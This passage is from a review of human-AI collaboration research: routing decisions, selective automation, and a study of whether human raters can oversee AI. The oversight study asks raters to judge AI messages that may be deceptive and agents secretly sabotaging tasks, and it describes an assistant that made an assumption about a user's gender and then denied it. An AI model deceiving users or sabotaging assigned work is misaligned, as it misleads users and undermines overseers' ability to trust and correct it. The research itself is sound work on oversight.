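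They attribute the tree's lead to how badly people handle disagreement with an AI. In an average set of 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13. The table shows how many of these cases ended in a right decision.

| | With AI advice | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21 cases) | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, first person right (13 cases) | 10.4 | 6.1 |
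| Total | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34 percent of cases where it was right and 20 percent where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory, which draws a distinction similar to the one between discrimination loss and reliance loss. They convert both percentages to positions on a bell curve. The distance between the positions measures discrimination, here the ability to tell good advice from bad, and their average measures general willingness to accept advice. The discrimination score is about 0.4, where 0 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The average shows a clear general reluctance to switch. When the AI is usually right, both the limited discrimination and the reluctance reduce accuracy.

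A model built on these two quantities correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. The model uses switching rates from the same data, and those rates almost determine the accuracy of advised people, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The model still helps locate the problem. Explanations should improve discrimination, but Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of improvement in the datasets that included explanations.

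They also compared the tree directly with explained advice in 16 experimental conditions from four datasets and report that the tree was more accurate in 11. Only 4 of those 11 differences have intervals that exclude zero. Three of the four come from hotel-review conditions in which people saw highlights or examples but not the AI's answer, so they couldn't have followed it. The fourth comes from the melanoma study, where the tree beat explained advice by about 3 points. In the hotel-review conditions that did show the AI's answer, people with advice did better than the tree, by up to 6 points. Unaided people barely beat chance on those reviews, so a second person broke ties almost at random, while the AI was far more accurate.

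The choice of tie-breaker also mattered in the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice. The tree beat advice by 6 to 17 points when the tie-breaker was among the most accurate third of people, but lost by 1 to 3 points when the tie-breaker was among the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgement and call in a senior doctor only for disagreements.

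The tree has a serious weakness in cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases people are there to catch. In these cases it was about 12 points less accurate than people given the AI's advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. A person who correctly disagrees with the AI will usually keep her answer if she makes the final decision. The tree instead sends the case to someone new, who is fairly likely to make the same mistake as the AI. The tree is still more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

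People keep a good deal of control under this procedure. On yes/no questions, every final answer is one that at least one person reached independently. But no individual has the final say, and the first person cannot defend or reconsider their answer.

### Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about

Unlike the tree, which adds human work, selective automation reduces it by letting the AI settle the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false and could search the web. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. GPT-4o gave no reasons, so the experiment tests advice in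 general rather than explanations.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. This let the researchers estimate how accurate people are at each probability and compare that with the accuracy of following the AI.

| Probability shown | People's accuracy | Accuracy of following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% likely to be true | 73% | 76% |
| 57% likely to be true | 64% | 57% |
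| 81% likely to be true | 79% | 81% |

Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to predict how several policies would perform. People improved accuracy when the AI was unsure and reduced it when the AI was confident. The best rule is therefore to automate cases where following the AI is more accurate, which were those where the AI gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent.

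| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested the four policies that involve people, along with a simplified display that could show only three different probabilities. Measured accuracy was within 1.6 points of every prediction. That margin is larger than some of the gaps in the table, but the main comparisons held up. The policy in the last row was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, so people contributed to its accuracy. Showing them the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no detectable difference. A probability near 50 percent gives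 people little information, and they never see the confident cases, where it would be more useful.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence against showing explanations when the AI is uncertain. The experiment by Jain and colleagues suggested that a quotation from a relevant web page can be informative even when the AI is completely uncertain whether the statement is true.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at why people did worse than a confident AI. Participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight but overweighted their own information. When they reported that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29 percent of the time. This suggests that an explanation meant to build trust in the AI would address the wrong problem, at least on this task. Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was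 at 50 percent, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information.

Selective automation was more accurate than having people judge every claim, and it needed fewer human judgements. However, people don't control the cases where the AI is confident, so if it gives a wrong answer with 95 percent confidence, nobody sees the mistake. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, selective automation isn't an option, but showing people the AI's probability raises accuracy by about 6 points compared with no help.

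In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would send a much smaller, though still substantial, share of statements to people than it did with GPT-4o, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated this without new participants, so it assumes that people would respond to the better AI's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

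### Learning when to ask and what to show

Designers can also train a system to decide when to ask a person and how to use her answer. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, add a third decision, what to show her. They call people impressionable because their answers depend on how the AI's output is presented, for instance with a high confidence figure or a warning. Many earlier theoretical models assumed a person would give the same answer either way.

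For each case, the system predicts the total penalty for every option, which is the expected penalty for a wrong answer plus, if it asks a person, a penalty for using her time. In an invented example, the penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.10 for using a physician's time.

| Option | Chance of a wrong answer | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI's answer | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
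| Ask the physician and show her the AI's answer | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Ask her, hide the AI's answer and combine the two | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The system would ask the physician and hide the AI's answer. On a busy day when her time costs 0.20, the last option would total 0.35 and the system would use the AI's answer instead. Gao and colleagues designed their method to adapt to such changes without retraining. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its choices are close to the best available from a given set of rules. The method requires data on how people responded to each form of display, which few organisations will have collected.

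In three tests, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better. One test used simulated people and another used recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, so these results do not yet show how people would respond to the system in use. People would also have little control, because the system determines whether to consult them, what they know about the AI's view and how much their answers count. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that people might exaggerate their answers if they know that a formula will combine them with the AI's.

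### A test on overseeing AI systems

Most of these datasets concern photographs, reviews or simple factual claims. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested both assistance and routing on the kind of judgement people make when they supervise AI. Its 3,957 questions come from eight datasets. In some, raters decide whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive, an agent is secretly sabotaging its task, or a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others cover cultural knowledge, web research, reasoning puzzles, fairness, and which of two AI replies a user preferred. In total, 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements.

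Three raters answered each question in each condition, and Shi and colleagues mostly report the committee's answer, the most common of the three. Unassisted committees were right on 62.5 percent of questions, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3 percent. The opportunity was 12.7 percent, so oracle accuracy was 78.0 percent.

Two things make that opportunity look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers excluded datasets on which AI was already nearly perfect, which was their most common reason for rejecting a dataset. About half of the questions also had only two possible answers, so some of the committees' corrections must have been lucky guesses. On the questions set aside for testing, oracle accuracy was 79.1 percent when Sonnet was paired with people and 74.9 percent when it was paired with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence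 that people supply information that a second model doesn't. It may be, but random guesses would also match Sonnet's errors less often than another model's answers do.

They tested two forms of assistance. In the first, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence figure. Seeing alternatives was meant to help raters notice when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest for raters to fill in. It then split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

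| Committee accuracy | Unassisted | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| – where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| – where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| – where Gemini was right | about 78% | about 89% |
| – where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

(The approximate figures follow from the overall scores and the reported changes.)

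Assistance barely changed the committees' overall accuracy, but assisted committees corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, which matters more for oversight. For example, on detailed plans that a robot should have refused, unassisted committees were right 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for committees that saw candidate answers and 84.9 percent for those that worked through subtasks.

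The details may explain why neither method worked as intended. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. In one conversation, an assistant gave a medical answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters correctly called the denial deceptive, but two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's reasons for both views called it honest. With subtasks, Gemini usually left nothing for the rater to do, and on the cultural questions it filled in 96 percent of the answers itself.

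These comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. The conditions ran as separate studies, and the records do not show that the researchers assigned raters to them at random. On the robot tasks, only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgements. Each method also used a different model, so the results can't show which method is better. On the web-research questions, the models could search when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. That may explain why committees who saw candidate answers did 26.3 points worse there than unassisted committees.

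Pooling three raters also changes the results. The table gives accuracy on the 3,163 test questions. The single-rater figures were calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

| | One rater | Committee of three |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| Three candidate answers | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Subtasks | 63.7% | 66.5% |

Single raters did better with either form of help than with none. Voting then added almost 6 points for unassisted raters but less than 3 for assisted ones, probably because people who have read the same AI output tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the difference between these gains comes from the cultural questions, so it may not hold for other questions. Committees that worked through subtasks beat both Gemini, at 64.9 percent, and unassisted committees. But single raters with the same help did not beat Gemini, and Sonnet alone scored 67.0 percent.

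Shi and colleagues also tested rules for routing between the committee and the model, based on the model's confidence and often also on how far the raters agreed. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources. Some pairings did slightly better. Across all the test questions, routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees reached about 68 percent accuracy, a significant gain of 0.9 points over Sonnet alone but far below the oracle's 79.1 percent.

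The rules failed because confidence didn't show where people could help. The AUC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement among raters. A model can also be consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the committee was right, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. One rule trained on both confidence scores chose Gemini every time and missed all 418 available corrections.

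Rules that used more than confidence did no better overall. Shi and colleagues trained some on the internal activity of a smaller model, and none consistently beat the better source. They also had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it, using patterns that Xu and colleagues had found when comparing people with GPT-5-mini. This was 1.1 points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On the robot, deception and sabotage questions, about 59 percent of the committees' possible corrections were missed by both this method and a rule based on how consistently the model answered. On the other datasets, only 3 or 4 percent were missed by both.
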